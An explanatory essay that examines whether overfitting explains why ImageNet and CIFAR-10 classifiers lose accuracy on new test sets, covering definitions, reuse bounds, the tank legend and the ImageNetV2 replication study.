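# Does overfitting explain why image classifiers do worse outside their benchmarks?

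## What benchmark accuracy measures and what counts as overfitting

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "teapot" or "golden retriever". Most current classifiers are neural networks. A training algorithm adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its labels match those that people gave to a large set of pictures. Researchers compare classifiers on benchmarks, which are public collections of labelled pictures. The usual measure is benchmark accuracy, the share of images in a fixed public test set that a classifier labels correctly. The best-known benchmark is ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 validation images. Most research groups report results on the validation images, so in practice these are ImageNet's test set.

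Classifiers that do well on ImageNet often do much worse on other photographs of the same kinds of object. Whether to call this overfitting has been disputed since at least 2019. That year, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues from MIT and IBM released a test set of household objects photographed at odd angles and in unexpected rooms, and reported in *ObjectNet* that leading classifiers lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on it. Dileep George, cofounder of the AI company Vicarious, told Axios in *An obstacle course to make AI better*, "This says that we have spent tons of our resources overfitting on ImageNet."

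In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure, and found that accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on it. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images and thought it was unlikely to come from years of tuning to the old test set. In her doctoral thesis, *Measuring Generalization and Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs concluded more generally that the true concern "is distribution shift rather than overfitting".

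George and Roelofs may not be contradicting each other at all. That depends on what each of them means by the word.

### Training sets, test sets and distributions

A program could score perfectly on its training photographs by storing each one with its label, yet be unable to classify a new one. Researchers therefore measure a model's accuracy on a held-out test set of photographs not used in training.

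The theory behind this practice treats the pictures as coming from a probability distribution, a usually unknown rule that fixes how likely each pair of picture and label is. The distribution depends on the list of classes, but also on lighting, camera angle, background, the age of the photographs and the choices of whoever sorted them. For example, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) studied CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten classes of very small images. They traced its images to the search keywords that had produced them and found that the most common keyword in the airplane class was "stealth bomber". Someone who photographs airliners at a civilian airport is sampling from a different distribution, even though "airplane" is the correct label for both sets of pictures.

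Sampling is independent when the choice of one picture does not affect the choice of the next. If the makers of a dataset shuffle a collection of pictures and split it into a training set and a test set, both sets are random samples from the same distribution. The test pictures are then in-distribution for any model trained on the training set. Pictures from a source with a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift.

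Under these conditions, a model's error on the test set is an estimate of its population error, the probability that it mislabels a picture drawn at random from the distribution. The estimate is good when the test set is large. For a test set of 10,000 images, Recht and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval at no more than one percentage point either way, and the 99.99% interval at no more than two. The estimate depends on the assumption that nobody used the test set to build or choose the model. It also applies only to the distribution the test set came from, so a high score on ImageNet supports a prediction about further pictures from ImageNet's distribution but gives no statistical guarantee about pictures from anywhere else.

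### Three meanings of overfitting

Textbooks mostly use "overfitting" to mean training-set overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of its training images and so is less accurate on fresh images from the same distribution. Grosse, in *Lecture 9*, his course notes on generalisation, applies the word to an algorithm that works well on the training set but fails to generalise. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* defines the generalisation gap as the difference between a model's fit on the training data and its fit on the test data, and a model with a large gap has overfitted. Detecting this requires only the training images and some fresh ones from the same source. A modest gap is normal, so overfitting is a matter of degree.

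Test-set overfitting, also called adaptive overfitting, comes instead from choosing models by their test scores. Suppose a researcher trains two hundred versions of a network with different settings and publishes the one with the best test score. That version won partly because it is good and partly because it was lucky on those test pictures, so its published score partly reflects that luck. Other groups then build on the winner and repeat the procedure on the same test set for ten years. Although no network trains on the test pictures, people's choices pass information about them into the models, which inflates the scores.

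An unused test set from the same distribution would reveal the inflation. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, already provides such a comparison. Entrants check their progress repeatedly against a public ranking, while a separate test set, used only once, determines the final ranking. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings across more than a hundred competitions and reported little evidence of substantial overfitting.

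In a looser sense, overfitting is any dependence on features of one dataset that do not hold elsewhere, even if they hold throughout that dataset's own distribution. Axios used this sense when it described overfitting as "teaching to the test", where a system passes a specific benchmark but does far less well in the real world. Researchers also use it this way. Barbu and colleagues warn that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on pictures from a new dataset) encourages "overfitting to particular datasets". Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists among the common complaints about benchmarks that researchers may overfit to them by "building models that exploit data artifacts". Detecting this kind of overfitting requires pictures from another source, because new pictures from the same source contain the same artifacts.

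Even specialists use "overfitting" in more than one sense. Schmidt (2023), who helped rebuild the ImageNet test set, has a slide headed "Three Forms of Overfitting" in the university lecture *Generalization bounds, scaling, multimodal models*. It lists three forms: test error above training error, re-use of the test set, and distribution shift. A few slides later, Schmidt uses the word only for re-use of the test set. The heading "Overfitting Is Surprisingly Absent" appears next to a drop of about 11 points that the lecture attributes to distribution shift.

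### Splitting a drop in accuracy into parts

Recht and colleagues replace the word with an equation. Let L stand for error, the share of pictures that a given model gets wrong. Let S be the old test set and D the distribution it came from, and let S' be the new test set and D' the distribution of that one. Then

L_S − L_S' = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D') + (L_D' − L_S')

The equation always holds because L_D and L_D' cancel. Its three bracketed terms separate the possible sources of a drop in accuracy. L_S − L_D is test-set overfitting, the amount by which the old test set understates the model's error on the distribution it was drawn from, together with a little chance variation in the old sample. L_D − L_D' is the distribution gap, the part of the drop caused by the change of distribution. L_D' − L_S' is sampling error in the new test set, which is due to chance alone because nobody had seen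 those images when the models were built. Because L measures error, a fall in accuracy makes the left-hand side negative.

Two hypothetical classifiers each label 80% of the old test set correctly and 68% of the new one, a drop of 12 percentage points.

| Invented figures | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the old test set, L_S | 20% | 20% |
| Error on the old distribution, L_D | 21% | 30.5% |
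| Error on the new distribution, L_D' | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Error on the new test set, L_S' | 32% | 32% |
| Test-set overfitting, L_S − L_D | −1 | −10.5 |
| Distribution gap, L_D − L_D' | −10.5 | −1 |
| Sampling error, L_D' − L_S' | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | −12 | −12 |

Classifier A is as accurate as its benchmark score suggests on pictures like the benchmark's, but less accurate on other kinds of pictures. Classifier B's 80% score is inflated, mostly by selection, and it would misclassify nearly a third of new pictures from the benchmark's original source. An outside observer cannot tell A from B, because the only measurable errors are those on the two test sets, and A and B have the same error rate on each.

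The equation does not include training error. If classifier A made mistakes on only 5% of its training pictures, it would have a generalisation gap of 16 points, a fair amount of training-set overfitting, but this would add nothing directly to the 12-point drop. Neither test set contains training pictures, so memorising the training set lowers a model's accuracy on both. Training-set overfitting can widen the drop only indirectly, by making the model more sensitive to a change of distribution, and the equation counts that effect in the distribution gap.

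The best way to separate A from B would be to measure L_D with a second test set from the original distribution. In their CIFAR-10 study, Recht and colleagues describe the ideal procedure as collecting one large set of images at the start, splitting it at random into a training set and two test sets, and keeping one test set unused. They knew of no such reserved test set for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. A rebuilt test set is the next best option, but how closely D' matches D depends on how carefully it was rebuilt, and nobody can check the match exactly because nobody has specified D. If the rebuilders unknowingly favoured harder images, the effect counts as part of the distribution gap, not as chance. Testing a single model can't separate these explanations, so Recht and colleagues tested many. Later models come from more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so if test-set overfitting were the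 main cause, we would expect them to overfit more.

### The network that learned the weather

An old AI legend makes a good test case for these definitions. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many versions of it, includes one that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published in 2008. In his version, Army researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a network on half of each set and withheld the rest, and the network labelled every withheld photograph correctly. The Pentagon then tried the network on photographs of its own, and the network did no better than chance. The tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. In the version told by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, a laboratory had developed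 two rolls of film differently, so one set of pictures was slightly darker.

Suppose the tank story is true. The network classified all 100 withheld photographs correctly, whereas one that had only memorised its training photographs would have been guessing. If its true error rate on such pictures had been above 3%, the chance of a perfect score would have been less than one in twenty. There was therefore almost no training-set overfitting. Test-set overfitting requires repeated selection on the withheld pictures, and in this version of the story the researchers looked at them only once. In Minsky's version, the network would have kept classifying new frames from the same two rolls correctly, because darkness did predict a tank on those rolls. Practically all of the loss in accuracy is therefore due to the distribution gap. The network had learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label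 in the training distribution but is not what makes the object what it is. This is overfitting only in the loose sense.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who told the story in 1992, doubted that this could be called a failure to generalise. They wrote that one could equally well say the network had been using a different definition of the category all along.

The story of the tank-detecting network that learned only to tell bright pictures from dim ones probably did not happen, at least not as people tell it. No version leads back to a primary source. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the date is anywhere from the 1960s to the 1990s. The most likely origin is a question from the audience at a talk. In an email reproduced in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalls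 a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where he suggested that such a network had merely learned to detect brightness. There is no record that anyone confirmed his suspicion.

The phenomenon has been measured independently of the legend. The same essay cites a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros, which used an older type of classifier. A "car" detector trained on ImageNet scored 57% on ImageNet's cars and 36% on those of another dataset.

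On one online forum, a reader took the tank story as a sign of how common overfitting is. Another replied that it wasn't overfitting, because the training photographs were not a fair sample of the pictures the army cared about. A third agreed but objected to the statistical wording, since the photographs could be independent draws from a single distribution that was the wrong one. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also distinguishes dataset bias from overfitting, and adds that some people who retell the story unknowingly turn it into one about overfitting. In their versions, the network already fails on withheld photographs from the original batch, which would be overfitting in the textbook sense.

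### Where the disagreement is about words and where it is about facts

The forum readers all accepted the same account of what the network did and differed only over what to call it. Much of the dispute over ImageNet is also about terminology. If George meant "overfitting" in the loose sense, he was claiming that ImageNet classifiers have a large distribution gap, and Recht and colleagues agree. If he meant that years of competition had inflated the scores on ImageNet's own test set, they do disagree, but ObjectNet is the wrong evidence for his claim. Its pictures differ from ImageNet's by design, so a drop in accuracy on them cannot show how much of the old score was luck.

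The choice of word still matters, because each meaning implies a different way to close the accuracy gap. If the cause is training-set overfitting, more training pictures from the same source should narrow the gap. If it is test-set overfitting, a fresh test set from the old distribution should make most of the gap vanish by bringing the benchmark score down to the level of the score on the new pictures. If the cause is the distribution gap, neither measure should do much, but training pictures from different sources might help.

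Ten thousand more frames from the same two rolls would leave the imaginary tank network measuring brightness, while a few hundred pictures of tanks in sunshine and empty woods under cloud would make brightness useless as a cue. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and no single cue that anyone could remove this way, so experiments are needed to find out whether more varied pictures would help ImageNet classifiers. They might also help only up to a point, with the rest of the gap coming from how these networks learn. George seems to have had something like this in mind when he asked Axios what assumptions the human brain makes about the world.

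## What theory says about overfitting and about changed test data

Image classifiers often have far more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than training pictures, and older statistical theory gave good reason to expect such models to overfit. In 2017, researchers tested how much standard networks could memorise by replacing every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one and training the networks with their usual settings. The random labels had no connection to the pictures, yet the networks fitted all of them, and training took longer only by a small factor. On pictures they had not seen, the networks were wrong about 90% of the time, which is chance with ten classes. On ImageNet, a network called Inception fitted 95% of the random labels for 1.2 million pictures.

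The experiment shows that one common way of proving that a model will generalise fails for these networks. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best model in a family can match random labels, and theorems use it to set an upper limit on the generalisation gap. For a family that matches random labels perfectly, the limit is so high that any classifier would satisfy it. But a useless upper limit is no evidence that the gap is large. The same types of network, trained on the true labels, classified most fresh pictures correctly, even without regularisation, which means techniques that discourage memorising. With all of these switched off, Inception labelled 59.8% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, about 18 percentage points less than with them on, while guessing would get 0.1%. The experiment therefore proves that networks can memorise, but not that memorising makes them less accurate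 when the labels are real.

### Benign overfitting

In some cases a model fits its training set perfectly, wrong labels included, and still does nearly as well on fresh data as any model could. Theorists call this benign overfitting. Suppose a training photograph of a golden retriever is labeled "teapot". A rigid model can fit that label only by moving its boundary between retrievers and teapots, which changes its answers for many other pictures. But a very flexible model can make an exception that covers only this photograph and its near-duplicates. Photographs can differ in so many ways that a new picture of a retriever will almost never fall inside the exception.

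A model's error on new data depends heavily on which perfect fit the training algorithm finds. A linear model with more input features than training examples can fit every label in infinitely many ways, and some of these fits do terribly on new data. The usual training algorithm, started from zero, finds the fit with the smallest weights. The 2017 group fitted a related model exactly to the training labels of MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and its test error was only 1.2%. Small weights can't be the whole explanation, because when the group preprocessed the images differently, the weights became larger and the test error halved.

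Overfitting can do more harm than this. When the group randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted every label, and test error rose steadily as the share of random labels grew. Part of the rise must come from having fewer correct labels to learn from, so it does not measure the harm done by memorising the wrong ones.

### Reusing a test set

Statisticians can put a number on test-set overfitting, provided that nobody chose the models by their test scores. Take one such model and a test set of n pictures. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, the chance that its test accuracy differs from its true accuracy by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For k models, the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, 2k·exp(−2nε²). This step is called the union bound. Setting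 the sum equal to a small risk δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k test scores are then within ε of the models' true accuracies. Testing more models increases ε only slightly, because k appears only inside a logarithm. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and δ = 0.05, ε is about 1.0 percentage point for a thousand models and 1.3 points for a million.

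Even this is pessimistic, since the formula allows for models with accuracy near 50%, whose scores vary most by chance. The formula guarantees one-point precision for only about 550 models. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculated more exactly for models with 75.6% accuracy, the average among the ImageNet models they studied, and could guarantee the same precision for 257,397 models.

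The derivation assumes that the test pictures are independent draws from the distribution of interest and that researchers fix all k models before seeing any test score. The second assumption is clearly false for ImageNet research. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that it fails as soon as someone designs a second model after seeing the first one's score.

When researchers use earlier scores to choose the next model, the union bound has to cover every model they might have tested. A test on n pictures has n + 1 possible results. If each result can lead to a different next model, the model tested in round k could be any of (n + 1)^(k−1) models. With that number in place of k, the logarithm in the formula becomes roughly k·ln n. The limit then grows like √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of √(ln k / n).

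A simple form of cheating shows that this growth is real and not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose someone labels a two-class test set of n pictures by tossing a coin, and submits k such lists of labels. Each list's score differs from 50% by an amount on the order of 1/√n. The cheat reverses every list that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote among the lists for each picture. Each list is now slightly more likely to be right than wrong on a test picture, and combining k lists multiplies that advantage by about √k. The final list beats 50% on the test set by an amount on the order of √(k/n), but the same procedure does no better than chance on new pictures.

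| Models tested on 50,000 images | Largest error if fixed in advance (5% risk) | Worst case if chosen adaptively, √(k/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0 points | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 1.1 points | 45 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 points | no limit |

The right-hand column leaves out constant factors, so it gives only orders of magnitude (the coin-tossing scheme reaches about a third of the listed value). Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, count hundreds of published results on the ImageNet test set and think unpublished trials probably add thousands more. If researchers had fixed all those models in advance, luck could not explain a drop of 11 to 14 points on a rebuilt test set. They did not, so the general worst case applies. It is large enough to account for the whole drop,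 so theory alone cannot rule out test-set overfitting.

### Why practice may fall short of the worst case

Recht and colleagues found little sign of test-set overfitting when they rebuilt the test sets, which suggests that ordinary research is far from the worst case. One reason is that researchers are trying to build good classifiers, while the coin-tossing scheme is designed to overfit the test set.

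Feldman and colleagues deliberately overfitted to the ImageNet test set. They started with a network that labelled 75.1% of the test images correctly and used 5,200 queries, each of which returned one accuracy score, to raise its test score without improving the network. A version of the voting scheme that took into account the network's confidence in each label gained 0.42 points. Attacking only the 10,000 images on which the network was least confident raised the gain to 1.44 points, and choosing only between the two labels the network rated most likely for each image raised it to 3.0. That is far below √(k/n), which is 32 points for 5,200 queries. Researchers are also unlikely to carry out such an elaborate attack by accident.

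Part of the protection comes from the number of classes, because learning that a label is wrong reveals the right one when there are two classes but leaves 999 candidates when there are 1,000. Feldman and colleagues proved that with m equally likely classes, k queries and n test images, the worst-case gain over guessing grows no faster than the larger of √(k/(nm)) and k/n, apart from logarithmic factors. On ImageNet, k/n is the larger beyond about 50 queries. At 1,000 queries it is 2 points, compared with 14 for √(k/n). The omitted logarithm is about 11, so 2 points is a rough estimate rather than a guaranteed limit. They left open exactly how much overfitting is possible for a given number of classes, queries and images. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) claims to resolve this question.

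It is unclear how far the theorem applies to real benchmarks. It assumes an analyst who knows nothing about the labels, whereas a real analyst starts from a good classifier. The right label was among the attacked network's top two guesses for 85.3% of the images, so for most images the analyst can rule out nearly all of the thousand classes from the start. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, call the theorem's distribution unnatural and its implications for ImageNet unclear.

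Mania and colleagues offer a different explanation, that image classifiers tend to fail on the same pictures. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that both models were right or both were wrong 85% of the time on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%. If a test set happens to contain unusually many pictures that suit one model, similar models will also score too high on it, so testing them adds few new chances of a lucky result.

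Accounting for this similarity roughly quadrupled the number of models that ImageNet's test set can evaluate at one-point precision, to about a million. If some pictures are easy for every model and mistakes on all the others are independent, the number rises to about 100 million. Arora and Zhang object that this assumption is hard to verify. Mania and colleagues concede that ImageNet models do not satisfy it exactly, but think the true number is probably higher still.

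These counts all apply to models fixed in advance. For adaptive testing, the proof requires all the models a researcher might have tested to be similar, including those the researcher would have tried only if earlier results had been different. The closest evidence comes from an automatic search that designed networks for CIFAR-10 and used earlier results to choose later designs. Twenty networks from the search agreed on 97.5% of images on average, but their accuracy was 96.8%, and independent mistakes at that level would already give about 94% agreement. Mania and colleagues expect several explanations to work together. For example, researchers may ignore any model that fails to beat the previous best, which limits how much they learn from the test set.

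### Counting the bits in a recipe

Arora and Zhang avoid the tree of possible models by counting the bits needed to describe each model. There are only 2^b descriptions of b bits, so 2^b can replace k in the formula for models fixed in advance, and the limit then grows like √(b/n). The description can be a short recipe, because another laboratory can use one to reproduce a published network from its own random starting values. Listing the network's millions of parameters instead would make b too large for the limit to be useful.

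The length of a recipe depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knew everything known to science when the test set was created, then slept like Rip van Winkle until asked to reproduce the result. Telling this referee to train with momentum, an older technique, takes only a few words. Batch normalisation was invented later and may have become popular because it scored well on this test set, so the recipe must define it in full, which takes about 100 bits.

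They applied the method to ResNet-152, a widely used ImageNet network. Describing its recipe took between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they encoded English and whether the referee already knew AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. ResNet-152's measured top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the right label is not among its five best guesses, was 4.49%. With 95% confidence, the true error is at most 7.39% using the 426-bit count and at most 9.49% using the 1,032-bit count. These bounds allow for 3 to 5 percentage points of test-set overfitting.

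The drop of 11 to 14 points on the rebuilt test set was in ordinary accuracy, which counts only the model's best guess. Recht and colleagues measured an ordinary error of 21.7% for ResNet-152 on the old test set. At that error rate, Arora and Zhang's formula limits test-set overfitting to about 5 to 8 points, which is less than the drop. This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that something else is involved, though it depends on how one counts bits. Arora and Zhang assumed one bit per character of English and left a precise estimate for technical prose to later work.

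### A limit on error under a changed distribution

None of these limits applies to pictures from a different distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one distribution can be expected to work on another. Let L_D(h) be the error of a classifier h on the old distribution D, and L_D'(h) its error on the new distribution D'. For every classifier in a given family,

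L_D'(h) ≤ L_D(h) + ½d + λ

Here λ is the best joint error, the smallest sum of error on D and error on D' that any single classifier in the family achieves. It is large when the labels conflict, because then no classifier does well on both datasets. For example, one team of labellers might call a picture of a laptop on a desk "laptop" and another might call the same picture "desk".

The divergence d measures how differently the family's classifiers behave on the two distributions. Two classifiers in the family may disagree at different rates on pictures from D and pictures from D', and ½d is the largest difference between those rates for any pair. Ben-David and colleagues also proved a cruder bound that uses the largest difference between the probabilities D and D' assign to any set of pictures. Nobody can estimate that quantity reliably from a finite sample, and it includes differences between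 D and D' that affect no classifier in the family.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. If h mislabels a picture, then either h* mislabels it too or the two disagree about it. So L_D'(h) is at most L_D'(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on D'. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on D by at most ½d. Whenever they disagree about a picture from D, at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on D is at most L_D(h) + L_D(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, with λ = L_D(h*) + L_D'(h*). Ben-David and colleagues state the theorem for two classes, but this argument works for any number. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes later results that keep the same idea but measure the divergence in other ways.

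An idealised version of the tank story shows what the bound gives when a classifier fails without overfitting in the textbook sense. In D, every picture with a tank is dark and every picture of empty forest is bright. In D', half the pictures contain tanks, and brightness is unrelated to whether a picture contains one. The rule "dark means tank" makes no mistakes on D and is wrong half the time on D'. If the family contains only one other rule, which recognises tanks by their shape and is always right, then λ is zero. The two rules always agree on D but disagree on half of D', so ½d is 50%. The bound is therefore 0 + 50% + 0 = 50%, which equals the brightness rule's error on D'.

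For large networks the bound is usually far too loose to be useful. One way to estimate this kind of divergence is to train a classifier to tell pictures from D and D' apart. The better it does, the larger the divergence. But a network that can memorise random labels can separate almost any two batches of training pictures, even two from the same distribution. The estimated divergence is then as large as it can be, and the resulting bound on the error is 100% or more.

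The bound is also the same for all classifiers with the same error on D. The shape rule and the brightness rule both have zero error on D, so the theorem gives both the same 50% limit, even though the shape rule makes no mistakes on D'.

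## New test sets built to match the old ones

In theory, test-set overfitting could explain the whole drop in accuracy on a new ImageNet test set, so measurements are needed to answer the question. Neither CIFAR-10 nor ImageNet has a reserved second test set, so Recht and colleagues built new test sets by returning to the sources of both datasets and repeating the original selection as closely as they could.

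### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million 32-by-32-pixel images that other researchers gathered by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Paid students picked out the images that showed the right kind of object, and CIFAR-10's creators checked their choices. Images from the same searches were left over for every keyword.

To build the test set CIFAR-10.1, Recht and colleagues found each CIFAR-10 image in Tiny Images and noted its keyword. The 25 most common keywords in each class covered more than 95% of the dataset. One researcher then did the job of the students who labelled CIFAR-10, looking through its images for each keyword and picking similar ones from the unused Tiny Images, about 9,000 in all. A second researcher removed any that were unclear or broke the original labelling rules. The team drew about 2,000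 of the remaining images at random, in the same keyword proportions as CIFAR-10, so that stealth bombers were as common in the new airplane class as in the old one. They also removed near-copies of CIFAR-10 images, and they ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

ImageNet was harder to copy because its labels came from a large crowd of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Recht and colleagues copied the validation set, since nearly all of its images came from the photo site Flickr. They searched Flickr for the name and synonyms of each class, mostly among photographs from the year after ImageNet's makers stopped collecting. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on a network trained on ImageNet and so favour images that such networks classify easily. The searches produced 208,145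 candidate images.

Annotators saw 48 pictures at a time, together with the definition of a class, and selected the ones that showed it. At least ten people judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how readily people accept the label. Recht and colleagues mixed some of the old validation images into every task, so the same annotators also judged a sample of the old test set. For each class, they sorted these old images into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, four of the ten new ones came from that bin.

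Finally, the researchers reviewed every picture themselves and replaced unsuitable ones over 33 rounds. At one point, about half of the "great white shark" pictures showed museum models or statues, a higher share than in ImageNet, so they replaced some with pictures of live sharks. The review raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, by about 4 points, so it cannot have caused the drop. The finished set of 10,000 images is the main version of ImageNetV2.

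### The drop and the order of the models

Recht and colleagues tested 34 models on CIFAR-10.1 and 67 on ImageNetV2. They ranged from methods that predate deep networks to the best models of 2018.

| Model | Accuracy on old test set | Accuracy on new test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG, a standard network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
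| CIFAR-10: random features, an older method | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
| ImageNet: best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error is about one point for both new test sets, too small to explain the drops. The ranking of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10.1, no model moved by more than four places out of 34, and the best model stayed first.

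The new accuracy of a model was also easy to predict from its old accuracy, using a straight line for each dataset:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

An extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.1 on ImageNetV2. The 95% confidence intervals for these slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet.

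These slopes are the main evidence against test-set overfitting. If much of the progress had come from tuning to the old test set, each further point of accuracy on it should have brought smaller and smaller gains on the new one. The slope would be below 1, and in the worst case the line would become flat. Recht and colleagues found no such flattening on either dataset, and concluded that most of the drop comes from a distribution gap between the old and new test sets.

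The slope of 1.7 may only reflect how close the better models are to 100% accuracy, rather than showing that they are sturdier. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model in which every picture has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct label depends on the difference between them through a normal curve. If all pictures become harder by the same amount, a nearly perfect classifier loses fewer percentage points than one in the middle of the range. Converted to positions on a normal curve, the CIFAR-10 accuracies in the table fall by 0.45 standard deviations for the best network, 0.44 for VGG and 0.50 for random features. These drops are similar, so uniformly harder pictures would produce roughly the slope that Recht and colleagues found.

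On ImageNet, the same conversion gives a loss of 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for the best network. If the best network had lost only as much as AlexNet, it would have scored 73.7% on ImageNetV2 instead of 72.2%. That 1.5-point difference could be a sign of growing overfitting, but a wider spread of difficulty among the new pictures would have the same effect.

### Could every model have overfitted equally?

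Recht and colleagues concede a gap in their argument. If tuning had inflated every ImageNet score by the same 11 points, neither the ranking nor the slope would have changed. Only overfitting that grows from one model to the next would change the slope.

The models differ so much that it would be odd if they had all overfit equally. AlexNet predates most of the tuning, yet it lost more points than the best network of 2018. Recht and colleagues also wrote their own code for the random-features and Fisher-vector models, which had long since stopped being competitive. Those models lost 15 and 11 points.

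A better test is to change which pictures a model trains on. Recht and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training set into five parts. For each part, they retrained existing networks from scratch, using their published settings, on the other four parts plus the old test images, then tested them on the part left out. If years of tuning had fitted those settings to quirks of the old test images, accuracy should have fallen on the held-out parts. One strong network scored 97.1% on the old test set, between 97.2% and 97.4% on the five held-out parts, and only 93.0% on CIFAR-10.1.

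They did the same with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The right label was among its five best guesses for 92.5% of images in the old validation set, about 92.6% in each of five held-out parts of the training set, and 84.7% in ImageNetV2. The check isn't perfect, because researchers also choose settings that work well on the training images. The training images also come from several search engines and may be slightly easier than the Flickr images in the validation set, which could hide a little overfitting. To hide enough overfitting to explain the drop on ImageNetV2, the training images would have to be easier by almost exactly the size of that drop.

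A distribution gap is hard to confirm on CIFAR-10 because nobody could find the difference between the two distributions. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell old test images from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Adding half of CIFAR-10.1 to the training set raised a VGG network's accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to at most 85.4%. Both experiments used at most a few thousand new and old test images, so they could have missed a subtle difference. Still, the case for a distribution gap on CIFAR-10 rests mostly on ruling out the alternatives, whereas on ImageNet there was a more specific lead.

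### Selection frequency and the three versions of ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates. MatchedFrequency, the set described above, matches the selection frequencies of the old validation images. Threshold0.7 contains only images that at least 70% of annotators selected, and TopImages contains the ten images selected most often in each class.

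| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old test set |
|---|---|---|
| Old validation set | 0.71 | – |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets come from the same website and, as far as the researchers could tell, have correct labels. Yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the hardest and the easiest, about the same as the spread among all the convolutional networks they tested that were better than AlexNet. On TopImages, the drop in accuracy disappears. That would be strange if the old scores were heavily inflated, although a set of very easy pictures could hide some inflation.

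In the table, accuracy is nearly 12 points lower on MatchedFrequency than on the old validation set, even though MatchedFrequency has a slightly higher selection frequency and should be slightly easier by that measure.

### How noisy measurements made the new set harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this discrepancy to the matching step. Ten annotators give only a rough estimate of the share of all annotators who would accept a label. If eight out of ten accept the label for a new Flickr picture, that probably overestimates its true share, because most raw search results are poor examples of their class. An old ImageNet picture with the same eight votes had already passed a similar check, so its votes are more likely to underestimate its true share. Matching pictures by their votes therefore tends to pair a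 worse new picture with a better old one, even though the votes are unbiased for each picture taken alone.

Engstrom and colleagues worked out the size of the effect in a simplified case. They let the true selection frequencies of the Flickr candidates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and those of ImageNet a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which leans towards higher values. With n annotators per picture, the selection frequencies in the matched set are then distributed as

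n/(n + α + β) × (ImageNet's distribution) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × (the raw candidates' distribution)

If α and β are both 2, ten annotators produce a set in which 29% of the pictures are effectively unfiltered candidates. With forty annotators the share falls to 9%, and adding more never brings it to zero.

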